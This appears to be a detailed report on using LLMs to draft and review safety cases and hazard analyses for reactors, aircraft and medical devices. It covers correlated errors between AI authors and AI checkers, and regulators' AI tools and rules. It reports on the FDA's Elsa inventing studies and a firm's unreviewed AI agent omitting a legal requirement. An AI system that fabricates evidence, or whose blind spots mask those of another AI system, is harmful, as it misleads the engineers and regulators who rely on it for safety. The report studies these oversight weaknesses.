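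The closest study in safety engineering is by Qi and colleagues (2023), who compared three ways of involving ChatGPT in STPA. These differed in how often ChatGPT and the experts exchanged information and whether the exchange went both ways. When the experts used ChatGPT only once and gave it little more than the names of the system and the method, it missed hazards that an earlier expert analysis had found. Repeated two-way exchanges worked best but took longer. Some of that improvement may have come from the extra expert time, and the model is now very old. Siddique calls for a trial in which safety engineers analyse the same system under all four arrangements, but nobody appears to have published one.

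### Which arrangement suits which task?

Siddique sensibly recommends deciding how people and AI divide the work for each activity, instead of once for the whole project. The most important distinction between activities is whether somebody has already found the hazards.

Having AI write the first draft is reasonable when reviewers have a source to check it against. Gordian converted an existing safety analysis into another format, and a reviewer can check that kind of draft line by line against the original. Checking takes little effort, and the reviewer can detect a missing row because the original contains it. Putting AI first is much riskier for the hazard analysis of a new design, which has no original to compare with. Tetteh and colleagues try to reduce that risk by having their tool stop after each section, ask the engineer for missing items and suggest areas where it may have overlooked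 hazards. This is better than presenting a finished table, but the engineer has still read the AI's list before answering.

For a new design, people should write the first list. If they then ask AI to look for gaps in it, they still do the full analysis themselves and also spend time considering each suggestion. A separate AI analysis takes longer because an engineer has to reconcile two full lists, which could take a working day. A day is reasonable for a reactor or an airliner, but may be too much for a minor software update. Adding more engineers who work independently takes far more staff time, and companies will probably do it only for the most dangerous systems.

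Medical imaging shows that having people do their own analysis before seeing the AI's is practical in routine work. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*, many approved AI products require the radiologist to read the image alone before a second look with the AI's results. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of studies on lung scans, found that using AI as a second reader lengthened reading times, while showing its results from the start shortened them. In two of the studies, which compared these approaches directly, radiologists found about two percentage points more of the nodules when they used AI as a second reader.

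Clerical use saves less time, which Siddique estimates at 30% of the time spent on supporting tasks, again without measurements. It suits formatting, numbering and cross-references, but some tasks that look clerical can affect the analysis. For example, an AI removing duplicates from a hazard table deletes a hazard if it merges "valve sticks open" with "valve sticks shut". If such mistakes were five times as likely as Siddique assumes, the share of hazards found would fall from 0.84 to 0.79. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which tasks the AI may do and check that it has kept to them. The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) warns that building the necessary processes around a generative AI tool may be more like "building a custom software system" than using a purchased program.

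Engineers may not like the safer arrangements. The veterinary radiologists who judged first rated the AI as less useful. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers at a Swedish company generally preferred a ready-made AI review to asking for help when they wanted it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that make people think before relying on an AI. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people tended to perform better with the systems they liked and trusted less. A company that chooses an arrangement based on users' preferences will probably end up with one where the AI goes first.

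Having people work first also gives them practice, a benefit the model leaves out. *The oversight paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) points out that people keep the skill needed to oversee AI through practice, and that they lose that practice when AI does the work. An engineer who has only corrected AI-drafted hazard tables may never learn to write one.

### How shorter schedules cancel the benefit

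Arrangements that rely on people's own analysis need enough time for it, and fast AI drafts make that time harder to justify. Siddique gives the example of a manager who cuts an analysis from 40 hours to 24. The document looks as complete as before because nobody can see the hazards that the engineers didn't have time to find, so the manager has no reason not to cut the schedule again.

Siddique's definition of the people-first arrangement includes this effect, but the formula leaves it out. With the same 40% cut that the AI-first example includes, the engineer finds 51% of the hazards instead of 85%, and the result is

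0.51 + 0.49 × 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.67

That is slightly worse than AI first. Without a cut in either arrangement, the figures are 0.90 for people first and 0.70 for AI first. The large advantage of putting people first therefore depends on giving them the time, and a cut of only about 8%, or just over three hours out of 40, cancels the whole benefit of adding AI. Three engineers working independently lose less from a cut, because one may find what another had no time to look for. Even after a 40% cut, the formula for independent work gives 0.85.

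These calculations assume that an engineer with 40% less time finds 40% fewer hazards. That probably overstates the loss, because people tend to find the obvious hazards early. The two British defence contractors described earlier had found roughly 49% and 67% of the hazards midway through their work and about 86% by the end. Had they found hazards at a steady rate, the midway figure would have been 43%. But time pressure also makes people rely more on the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the AI's advice influenced the medical experts' judgements more when they were short of time.

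A company can protect the analysis by setting a minimum number of hours for the engineers' own work before anyone runs the AI, and by saving time only on formatting and rewriting. Siddique would treat setting this minimum as a safety-critical decision, so a project manager could not reduce it just to meet a deadline.

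## Can a second AI system check the first?

Checking a draft with a second AI system takes almost no staff time, so a company short of engineering time will be tempted to do it. Some of this checking works well. How much it finds depends on what the checker can compare the draft with, and on whether it overlooks the same things as the AI that wrote the draft.

### Five kinds of automated check

The examples in this table come from Idaho's AI-drafted chapter and the cooling system with two pumps and two valves.

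| Check | Could catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each number to its source | A leak limit of 10,500 where the design document has 5,500 | A wrong number in the design document |
| Compare sections with each other | Four measuring channels in one passage, three in the next | The same wrong number in every section |
| Translate the argument into logic | Two valves that both depend on one controller | A dependency left out of the translation |
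| Score the argument against review criteria | A goal with no evidence under it | Flaws in evidence the checker has not seen |
| Generate defeaters | "The sensor may be in the wrong place" | Doubts about assumptions the argument never states |

Tracing numbers is the most dependable of these checks. A program lists every number in the draft with its unit and citation, then opens the cited document and checks that it gives the same number for the same quantity. Ordinary software can do the comparison, and an LLM is useful mainly for recognising that terms such as "leak rate" and "maximum leakage" mean the same thing. Sinha Roy and colleagues describe Idaho's engineering data as a "single source of truth", which gives the program one official value to compare with.

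The check is weaker when the source contains several plausible numbers, such as the safety limits and operating ranges that Gordian confused. Documents can also contradict each other, and then an engineer has to decide which is right. The Department of Energy wants a dedicated tool for documenting and resolving these discrepancies, according to Nuclear News.

Translating an argument into logic can expose a flaw that is spread across several pages. For the cooling system, an LLM might produce three rules:

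```
no water      if  (valve 1 shut AND valve 2 shut) OR (pump 1 fails AND pump 2 fails)
valve 1 shut  if  valve 1 sticks OR no command arrives
valve 2 shut  if  valve 2 sticks OR no command arrives
```

A program can then find every smallest combination of failures that stops the water. There are three: both valves stick, both pumps fail, or no command arrives. The third is the controller failure that the fault tree in the original safety case omitted. But the LLM might leave "no command arrives" out of the rules because the paragraph about the valves doesn't mention the controller. The program would then correctly derive from those rules that no single failure stops the water, which is false for the real plant.

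An engineer therefore still has to compare the rules with the drawings, though checking three rules takes much less time than checking a long argument. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) describes a system of this kind by Varadarajan and colleagues. An LLM extracts properties and operating conditions from the text of a safety case, and a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, does the reasoning.

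### LLMs as reviewers of safety cases

The most detailed test of LLMs as reviewers is the 2025 study by Yu and colleagues. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four human-written assurance cases, including one for a pump that gives patients pain relief on demand. Each LLM reviewed each case separately for each of the four steps in the GSN standard's review procedure, with three styles of prompt and five runs of each, for a total of 960 reviews.

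One of the researchers then scored every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). DeepSeek-R1 did best overall, using a prompt with step-by-step instructions and a worked example:

| Review step | Informative | Coherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the argument | 1.30 | 1.95 | 2.80 |
| Checking its form | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| Judging whether it is expressed fully | 1.25 | 2.10 | 3.00 |
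| Trying to defeat it | 1.10 | 2.15 | 3.00 |

The reviews were detailed but only moderately useful. The gap between detail and usefulness was widest for defeating the argument, which matters most for safety. A comment that names a goal, describes a flaw and proposes a fix looks like an expert's work even when the flaw doesn't exist.

In the pump's safety case, for example, two goals have the same label, G3. One is the claim that the design deals with the risk of giving too much of the drug, and it has no evidence under it. The other is the same claim about giving too little, and it has evidence. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported the missing evidence, but Gemini reported that both goals lacked it.

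All four models also missed some duplicated labels and unfinished goals. A short conventional program would find all of them every time, so a company that gives this job to an LLM makes the check worse.

The LLMs' false alarms about supporting documents were more understandable, because the documents weren't public and Yu and colleagues could not provide them. In the safety case for part of Baidu's self-driving system, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the same operational test logs supported two goals and might not be comprehensive enough for both. A certifier could reasonably ask the applicant about this. But DeepSeek-R1 had not read the logs, and its wording, "if the evidence is not comprehensive", could be applied to any evidence in any safety case.

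The models also disagreed about which cases were good. Each model rated the quality of the four cases, and the averages were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75 out of 5. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across the 12 combinations of review step and prompt, kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. An applicant could therefore get a good rating from one model and a poor one from another, and would have an incentive to submit the good one.

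The study had no expert list of the flaws in these cases, so it can't show what share of the flaws the LLMs found. It used models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models would very probably find more of the duplicated labels, but that doesn't mean they would find more of the serious flaws.

### Generating reasons to doubt

An LLM may be more useful for suggesting doubts, called defeaters, than for giving marks, because an engineer can ignore a bad suggestion. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time, with no other information about the system, and asked for every defeater it could find. The claims came from two safety cases, one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a small drone's battery. Experts had written 123 defeaters for these claims.

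GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the experts' defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17, or about 14%. This is a strong result for such an old model, though some matches were easy. For example, "The sensor may give wrong readings" is a fair objection to almost any claim that relies on a sensor.

GPT-3.5 missed 17 defeaters. Gohar and Lutz found that it struggled with defeaters that challenged an unstated assumption. For example, one claim about the collider depended on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The experts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since another signal of similar frequency could keep the system from detecting the loss. GPT-3.5 did not question the choice of signal. Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react to MCAS was of the same kind.

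GPT-3.5 also suggested five reasonable doubts about the drone that the experts had not listed. One was that the drone might use up its battery dodging birds, which do attack drones. Other suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as doubts based on budget constraints. Gohar and Lutz do not report how many of these an engineer would have to read for each good one.

If there are many defeaters, a company will want software to sort them. Rohlinger and colleagues tried to build a program that grades defeaters, using 172 that GPT-4 had written for the collider and for a car's adaptive cruise control. Two people had scored each one 0, 1 or 2 for how specifically it explained what was wrong, where, and why.

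The two people often disagreed. On the explanations of why a flaw mattered in the cruise control, they gave the same mark to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Both gave the top mark so often that chance alone would have produced 57% agreement:

kappa = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

Across both systems and all three questions, kappa ranged from this figure to 0.44.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained their program mainly on defeaters that the two people had marked the same way, then tested it on the disputed ones. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, but they appear to have counted a mark as correct if it matched either person's. This is easy to achieve, because when the two disagreed about what was wrong or why it mattered, one had given a 1 and the other a 2, so either mark would match one of them. When compared with each person separately, their preferred version scored between 0.43 and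 0.69.

One of the simplest versions tested scored 0.88 on the cruise control explanations, as high as any. A program that gave every explanation the top mark, and so filtered out nothing, would get the same precision (0.85) and recall (0.92). The 0.84 score is therefore very weak evidence that software can separate good defeaters from bad ones, and for now an engineer has to read them all.

### When both systems miss the same hazard

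Suppose a system has 100 hazards and the AI author misses 20 of them. If an independent checker also misses 20% of hazards, it misses four of those 20. If the checker works similarly to the author, it might miss 70% of those 20, leaving 14 hazards undetected.

| | Independent checker | Similar checker |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among the 20 hazards the author missed | 4 | 14 |
| Misses among the 80 hazards the author found | 16 | 6 |
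| Total missed | 20 | 20 |
| Hazards on both lists | 64 | 74 |

Both checkers find 80% of the hazards, so their suppliers could truthfully advertise the same figure. But a buyer needs to know how many of the hazards the first system missed would be found by each checker. The independent checker finds 80% of them, and the similar one finds 30%.

The overlap formula that Caseley and colleagues applied to the two defence contractors would not show that hazards were missing. For the similar checker, it gives a total of (80 × 80) / 74, or about 86 hazards. The two lists together contain 86, so the engineers would conclude that they had found every hazard, when 14 were still missing.

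Different LLMs tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking randomly among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

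*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. In the same study, LLMs acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. An AI checker might therefore rate a related model's hazard analysis too highly.

The 60% measures how often two wrong answers match, so it can't replace the 70% in the example, which is the chance that a checker misses a hazard the author has missed. Nobody appears to have measured that chance for hazard analyses, but researchers could calculate something close to it from existing results. Wu and colleagues gave nine models the same 1,000 records of car hazards. The most dangerous mistake was assigning no safety level to a hazard that needs one, and researchers could count how often a second model repeats the first one's mistake.

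A second AI system has to be accurate, as well as different from the first, to be a good checker. The models in the study by Yu and colleagues disagreed, which suggests that they don't all produce the same judgments, but disagreement doesn't show that any of them is accurate. Two people who rated safety cases by rolling dice would also disagree, and their ratings would be useless as checks on each other.

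Giving the checker different information probably helps more than using a different model. If a maintenance note about a locked valve is missing from the project's documents, no model that searches only those documents will find it. A checker that has accident reports from similar plants, or that uses STPA where the first system used FMEA, has a better chance of noticing something the first system missed.

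### What the nuclear regulator uses AI for

Regulators are supposed to be the independent check, but they have started using AI too. The NRC's main tool is an internal chatbot called SimplifAI. It launched in August 2025, runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). NRC's *How We Are Using AI* listed two AI tools in use in January 2026, SimplifAI and Microsoft's Copilot, and two more in preparation. The agency says it does not use AI as a substitute for professional judgement.

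Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* gives the clearest account of AI in actual reviews. An operator requests a power uprate to run an existing reactor at higher power. Uprate reviews cover about 120 technical areas and involve 17 technical branches of the NRC. SimplifAI summarises the application for project managers and checks whether it addresses the required elements. For technical reviewers, the staff are working on prompts that compare the application with earlier ones and check it against questions the NRC has asked before.

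Much of this checking is low-risk. A reviewer can easily confirm that a section is missing, and a list of questions from past reviews helps the reviewer remember to ask them. But the list can't include questions about a problem that no one has asked about before.

Another prompt deserves more caution. It asks SimplifAI to sort each technical section of an application into one of three bins under the NRC's graded approach, which gives some sections more review than others, and to explain each choice. If the tool puts a section in the wrong bin and the project manager accepts it, reviewers may spend too little time on that section. Nakanishi stresses that a person must stay involved and that the tool works best with carefully selected documents.

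### Has AI shortened nuclear licensing reviews?

On 25 June 2026, the NRC's chief data officer, Basia Sall, said that AI was shortening review times, by months according to the headline of Graham's report. The NRC has certainly become faster. Its *Licensing Efficiencies*, last updated in December 2025, gives planned and actual times for its safety reviews. The last column below compares them with SimplifAI's launch.

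| Review | Planned (months) | Actual (months) | Was SimplifAI available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1 | 21 | 18 | No |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | 14 | 10 | No |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor | 22 | 21 | No |
| NuScale US460 | 24 | 22 | No |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 | 27 | 18 | Only in the last few months |

Most of these reviews beat their schedules before the chatbot existed. The NRC credits other changes, such as reusing environmental information from Hermes 1 in the review of Hermes 2. It has also adopted deadlines of 12 and 18 months to match a presidential order and limited its outside experts' reviews to novel and noteworthy issues. On the same page, the NRC lists AI under current work and calls its use on an application for a uranium enrichment plant a pilot. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) also attributes cuts of up to eight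 months in construction permit schedules to administrative changes.

Sall said in March 2026 that most of the agency's AI uses were still pilots, according to FedScoop. SimplifAI was only ten months old in June, so any review finished by then that took longer than ten months began without it. Nobody has published a comparison of similar reviews with and without AI, so the public evidence does not show that AI has cut months from a review, though it may well have saved staff time on searching and comparing documents.

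Such a comparison will be difficult for new reactors because so few are reviewed. In five of the eight quarters up to March 2026, the NRC completed no new-reactor licensing actions in the category it tracks. Larger figures are projections, such as Dave's estimate that a new way of exchanging questions between applicant and regulator could cut review time by 65% and labour by up to 77%. Dave adds that this would need commitment from industry and government.

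The NRC's Inspector General, who audits the agency, listed planning for AI and assessing its impact among the agency's main challenges for 2026. The White House has since proposed cutting the Inspector General's funds by 24.2% and the agency's staff by 196 full-time posts in 2027, FedScoop reports. If Congress agrees, the NRC will have more reason to rely on AI because it will have fewer people, which will also leave fewer of them to check whether the AI works.

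### The FDA's Elsa and the aviation authorities

The FDA launched its own LLM tool, Elsa, for all staff in June 2025. The agency said employees were already using it to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans, summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and choose which sites to inspect. The agency's evidence of time saved was mainly testimony. In the announcement of an earlier pilot, an FDA official said AI had let him finish three-day review tasks in minutes.

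CNN's *FDA's artificial intelligence is supposed to revolutionize drug approvals* (2025) reported that FDA employees had seen Elsa invent studies and misrepresent real research. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary replied that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa, like other LLMs, could hallucinate, meaning generate false information.

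These accounts come from a few employees and don't give an error rate. They also concern an early version, so Elsa may have improved. An invented study is fairly easy to catch, because the reviewer can look for it and fail to find it. But if Elsa summarises a hundred reports about an infusion pump and leaves out the one that describes a new kind of failure, the reviewer has to read all hundred to notice.

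Aviation authorities have disclosed less. In 2025, after a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, the FAA said it was using machine learning and language models to search incident reports for patterns of risk. This use is promising because the applicant did not write the incident reports. Reviewing a manufacturer's fault trees is a different task, and no aviation authority appears to have published evidence that it uses LLMs for that.

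### When applicant and regulator use similar models

In the nuclear industry, both sides already use models from the same company. OpenAI made both GPT-4o, which drafted Idaho's chapter, and the model behind SimplifAI. The two may be different versions, but they could still miss the same errors.

The two AI systems can also rely on the same documents. Gordian could search the NRC's public document database, and SimplifAI answers from NRC documents. Suppose the NRC once accepted a safety analysis that assumed operators would close a certain valve within ten minutes. An applicant's drafting tool finds that analysis and copies the assumption into a new application. The regulator's tool then compares the application with past ones and reports that the assumption matches. The match is not independent confirmation, because both tools relied on the same document, and nobody has checked whether operators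 at the new plant can reach the valve in ten minutes.

An applicant can also run a similar checker before submitting. This helps find missing sections and wrong numbers, and it should give certifiers more complete applications. But an applicant who keeps revising a draft until the model finds no more flaws removes only the flaws that the model can detect. When the regulator runs a similar model, that model will find very little, and a clean result will give the certifier almost no information about the remaining flaws.

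The danger is greatest if the regulator reduces its human review. In the earlier example, the AI author and a similar checker both missed 14 hazards. If an engineer at the regulator would normally find half of these by studying the plant's drawings, seven remain. If the regulator cuts the engineer's time because of a clean AI report, and the engineer finds only a quarter, ten or eleven remain.

A regulator could reduce the overlap by choosing a model from a different company, although the evidence on correlated errors suggests this would solve only part of the problem. The regulator would also have to know which model the applicant used in order to choose a different one.

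## What do regulators require of AI-drafted evidence now?

Most rules on safety evidence predate LLMs and do not require applicants to disclose using them. They make the applicant responsible for accuracy and require competent people to review documents, however they were drafted. Britain's nuclear regulator went further in June 2026 with guidance that a safety case should disclose where and how its authors used AI. A regulator would need to know that an applicant had used a model before it could choose a different one.

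Regulators have written far more about AI inside products than about AI used to draft safety evidence. FDA has guidance on devices whose software contains AI, and aviation authorities are working out how to approve machine learning in aircraft. That kind of guidance covers an infusion pump that uses AI to choose a dose, but not an ordinary pump whose hazard analysis came from an LLM, because no AI runs in the ordinary pump. A hazard missing from that analysis could still harm the patient just as badly.

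The European Union's AI Act leaves the same gap. Its strictest requirements apply to AI with certain purposes, such as AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, and a tool that drafts a hazard table is not a component of the device. The Act also requires labels on AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. A confidential risk file for a notified body would not normally need a label.

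### The Purolea warning letter

In *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, FDA cited a maker of homeopathic drugs for failing to review documents that AI wrote. The letter concerns drug manufacturing, not the safety analysis of a device.

FDA investigators spent three days at the plant in October 2025 and found insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and a loading-dock door that exposed the production area to the outdoors. The company sold products without testing each batch for harmful microbes. It had not properly tested its ingredients either, including some at high risk of a contaminant that has killed people in other countries. Its quality unit, the staff who must approve or reject a drug company's work, had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before the drugs left the plant.

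The company told the investigators that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA's rules. It had used them to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which are the standing instructions for making each product.

FDA objected that the company had not reviewed the AI's results to make sure they were "accurate and actually compliant", but it did not object to this use of AI. The rule it cited, 21 CFR 211.22(c), dates from 1978 and does not mention software. It makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity.

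The investigators also found that the company had distributed drugs without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes products that meet specification. The company replied that it had not known the law required this, because its AI agent had never told it.

This omission was harder to catch than an error in the AI-written procedures because someone had to already know that the law required validation. FDA told the company that if it resumed production and used AI, an authorised person in the quality unit would have to review and clear any AI output. This review would help little if the person knew only what the AI had supplied. FDA also advised the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the entire operation. That audit would do more to reveal missing requirements, though FDA recommended it because of the violations as a whole.

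The letter is weak evidence of how FDA would treat a careful company. A plant with insects would probably have received a warning letter even if it had not used AI. A warning letter is also not a court ruling. The company had 15 working days to respond, and by then it had stopped making drugs. But the case shows that FDA can act against unreviewed AI documents under an old rule, and that a company cannot excuse a violation by blaming its AI.

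### Medical devices

Medical device makers have a similar duty of review under FDA's quality regulation, 21 CFR Part 820, which has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. They must manage risk throughout a product's development, use competent people, and review and approve documents before issuing them.

The risk file usually follows ISO 14971, the standard for risk management of medical devices. For each hazard, a reader must be able to trace the analysis, the risk evaluation, the controls, the evidence that the controls work and the judgement about any remaining risk. The file must also identify the people and the organisation that carried out the analysis. Suppose an LLM lists 200 hazards for a pump and an engineer approves them in an afternoon. The manufacturer can name the engineer, who is responsible for the result, but FDA's reviewer cannot tell from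 the name how the list was produced.

A manufacturer seeking clearance for a device similar to one already on the market must also state that it believes the submission is truthful and accurate and omits no material fact. This rule, 21 CFR 807.87, does not mention AI, but a manufacturer that never checked an AI draft would have little basis for that belief. In the European Union, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and so takes responsibility for the device, even if a notified body has reviewed its file.

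ISO 13485 also requires companies to validate the software they use in their quality management system before first use and, as appropriate, after changes, with an effort that matches the risk. This requirement plausibly covers an AI tool that drafts the risk file. To validate the tool, a company might set a minimum score, have the tool analyze several old pumps whose hazards the company knows well, and repeat the test when the supplier replaces the model. The company designs this test itself, so a passing score is weak evidence if the test is easy.

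In draft guidance from January 2025, FDA proposed seven steps for establishing that an AI model is credible enough to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft excludes AI that only helps write a submission, provided its use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

The same distinction would be harder to apply to a hazard analysis, because people often do the analysis as they write it. An LLM that shortens the sentences in a finished hazard table is helping to write, while one that also decides which hazards to include is doing safety work, but the resulting tables could look identical.

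### Aircraft, and when a tool needs qualification

American law on certifying airliners imposes the same duties whether a person or an LLM wrote the safety assessment. The rule behind the one-in-a-billion limit, 14 CFR 25.1309, requires an applicant to show that dangerous failures of an airliner's systems are improbable enough for their severity. The applicant must also certify to the FAA that it has complied with the rules. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required makers of airliners to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems such as MCAS that act on the controls without a command from the crew.

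Aviation also has detailed rules about trusting software tools. DO-178C, a standard for developing aircraft software, requires a tool to be qualified if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output in the way the standard prescribes. Qualifying a tool means gathering evidence that it does what its users rely on it to do. Another standard, DO-330, describes how to do this.

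How much evidence the tool needs depends on what its errors could do. The levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. For the most critical software, they are:

| What an error in the tool could do | Level |
|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 |
| Miss an error, when the company also uses the tool's result to justify skipping other work | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 |

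Human checking can remove the need to qualify a tool, because confidence in the output then comes from the check instead of the tool. If engineers verify every line of code a program generates, how the program works matters much less, because an unreliable program would only slow their work.

DO-178C covers aircraft software, not system safety assessments, so it does not directly determine whether an LLM that drafts fault trees needs qualification. But DO-330, which covers tool qualification, is meant to be usable in other fields, and applicants will find DO-178C's reasoning attractive. They could argue that their engineers check every gate and every number, so the LLM no more needs qualification than a word processor does.

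That argument holds only if the engineers check everything. Suppose an AI-drafted fault tree contains 300 failure rates and the engineers look up 60. The company is then relying on the tool for the other 240. If 2% of the rates are wrong, about five of the unchecked ones will be wrong.

Even checking all 300 rates would not reveal that the analysis omits a power cut. The exemption also assumes that people check a machine's draft as well as they check anything else, but the experiments on doctors, pilots and students described earlier give good reason to doubt this. An applicant could therefore follow the reasoning of DO-178C exactly and still have a weak check.

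By the same reasoning, an LLM needs no qualification if it drafts a fault tree that an engineer then verifies, but it does if it replaces the required human check of an engineer's tree, because it could miss an error. This is odd, since the second arrangement starts from an engineer's own analysis and may well be safer. An LLM that checks the tree in addition to a human reviewer needs no qualification, provided the human check stays complete.

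Qualifying an LLM would be difficult. Even at TQL-5, the company has to define what the tool must do and then show by testing that it does this under the conditions in which engineers will use it. A company can test whether a tool correctly compares each number with the cited document, and ordinary software can do most of that work, but it can't test whether a tool lists every hazard, because nobody has the complete list. An LLM can also give different answers to the same question, and a new version from the supplier would require new tests. Companies are therefore more likely to qualify small checking programs than the LLMs that write the drafts.

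The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning deal mainly with AI that runs in aircraft or supports their operation. They give companies limited help in checking an AI-drafted fault tree.

Other industries often start from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. It classifies development tools by their effect on the software that will run in the safety system. Compilers, which produce that software, belong to the strictest class, while text editors and tools for writing requirements belong to the lightest. An LLM that drafts a hazard analysis seems to belong with the text editors, although an omission in its draft could mean that nobody builds a needed safety system.

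More recent work on standards distinguishes AI inside a safety function from AI that helps engineers design one. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, makes this distinction, and ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn the report's advice into requirements. A technical specification is not binding by itself, so its effect will depend on whether regulators, customers or companies adopt it.

### American reactors

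10 CFR 50.9 requires information that an applicant gives the NRC to be "complete and accurate in all material respects", with no exception for honest mistakes or for software. If an applicant had submitted Idaho's AI-drafted chapter with a leak limit of 10,500 instead of 5,500, it would have broken the rule even if no one intended to mislead. Because the information must be complete, leaving out a protection system would also break the rule. An applicant that later identifies information with significant implications for public safety must notify the NRC within two working days.

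The rule does not mention AI, and it is unclear whether not disclosing that an AI wrote an analysis would count as a material omission. It would be much harder for an applicant to defend a statement that experienced analysts had performed a hazard analysis when they had only approved one written by an LLM.

The NRC's quality assurance rules, in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, also require design work to be verified by someone other than the people who originally did it. The company may hire contractors to do much of the work but remains responsible for it.

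An AI draft makes it less obvious who the original author is. Suppose a draft contains 20 errors, and any engineer who reviews it misses 40% of those present. If one engineer corrects the draft as its author and a second engineer then verifies it, about three errors remain:

20 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 3.2

But a company might treat the LLM as the author and the first engineer as the independent checker. It could then leave out the second engineer and still have a signature from someone who did not write the draft, even though eight errors would remain. To keep the protection the rule is meant to give, the company should count the engineer who corrects an AI draft as the author. The figure of three is optimistic because it assumes the second engineer finds the remaining errors as easily as the first would have.

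NQA-1, the American nuclear industry's quality standard, offers a choice similar to aviation's. Companies that use a computer program in a design analysis can verify the program beforehand or verify its results each time. For an LLM, only the second option is realistic, and it has the same weakness as in aviation.

Suppliers of drafting tools have a narrower responsibility. *10 CFR Part 53*, the NRC's optional newer framework for licensing commercial reactors, gives notice to people who knowingly supply applicants and licence holders. The equivalent notice in the older Part 50 warns suppliers of goods and services that the NRC can take action against them for deliberate misconduct. A supplier could therefore face action for knowingly selling a tool to insert false test results, but probably not because its LLM misread a table. In that case, the applicant would have to answer for the mistake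 and seek compensation through its contract.

In February 2025, the NRC was deciding whether to write a single guide on AI for its own staff, licence applicants and others. An official called the existing rules "fairly flexible enough" for AI but thought qualities such as explainability were harder to verify, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). The NRC reports that it held a public workshop on 15 September 2026 that covered its own uses of AI and its progress on regulatory questions about AI in the industry.

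### British reactors

British law sets goals for nuclear operators and lets them choose their methods. Every nuclear site licence requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes guides to help its inspectors judge whether a safety case is adequate.

ONR's current guide, *Safety cases*, has a paragraph on AI as an author, which asks operators to be open about which parts of a safety case AI contributed to and how. The examples are drafting text, compiling arguments and safety analysis, which cover nearly everything the tools in this field do. Operators must also oversee AI-generated material well enough to assure themselves that it suits its purpose and that the plant is safe.

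This is an expectation for inspectors to apply, not a law. An operator that concealed its use of AI would not automatically breach its licence, but it would give an inspector a reason to question the safety case. The paragraph also doesn't specify how much detail an operator should give. "We used an LLM to help draft chapters 3 to 7" is a limited disclosure, and an inspector would learn much more from a list of the hazards the LLM proposed, the documents it searched and the engineers who checked each part.

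ONR is also rewriting its broader principles, and the consultation draft sets a higher threshold for disclosing AI use. Under that draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), operators should oversee all AI-generated input but tell readers about it only where AI has "a substantial influence over content or analysis".

The threshold would matter for work that looks clerical but can delete a hazard, such as using an LLM to remove duplicates from a hazard table. The operator might sincerely regard this as tidying and not mention it, but should disclose it under the current guide's wording. The wording may change, because the consultation closed on 18 September 2026 and ONR (2026) planned to publish the final principles by the end of the year.

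Under both documents, the operator remains responsible. ONR states in the draft principles that a licence holder cannot delegate its prime responsibility for nuclear safety. According to the guide, owning a safety case means understanding its assumptions, being technically able to act on work others have produced, and involving the people who will use it. An operator whose engineers cannot explain why an AI-drafted safety case assumes that someone will close a valve within ten minutes would fail this test, even if the assumption were correct. The Nimrod's owners would also have failed it, because the aircrew did not know that their safety case existed.

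The guide is also part of an effort to simplify safety cases. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the guide replaced two older ones, and ONR wants operators to write practical documents that they use, rather than documents written mainly to satisfy the regulator. Operators could use LLMs to shorten their safety cases, but they could just as easily use them to make the documents longer.

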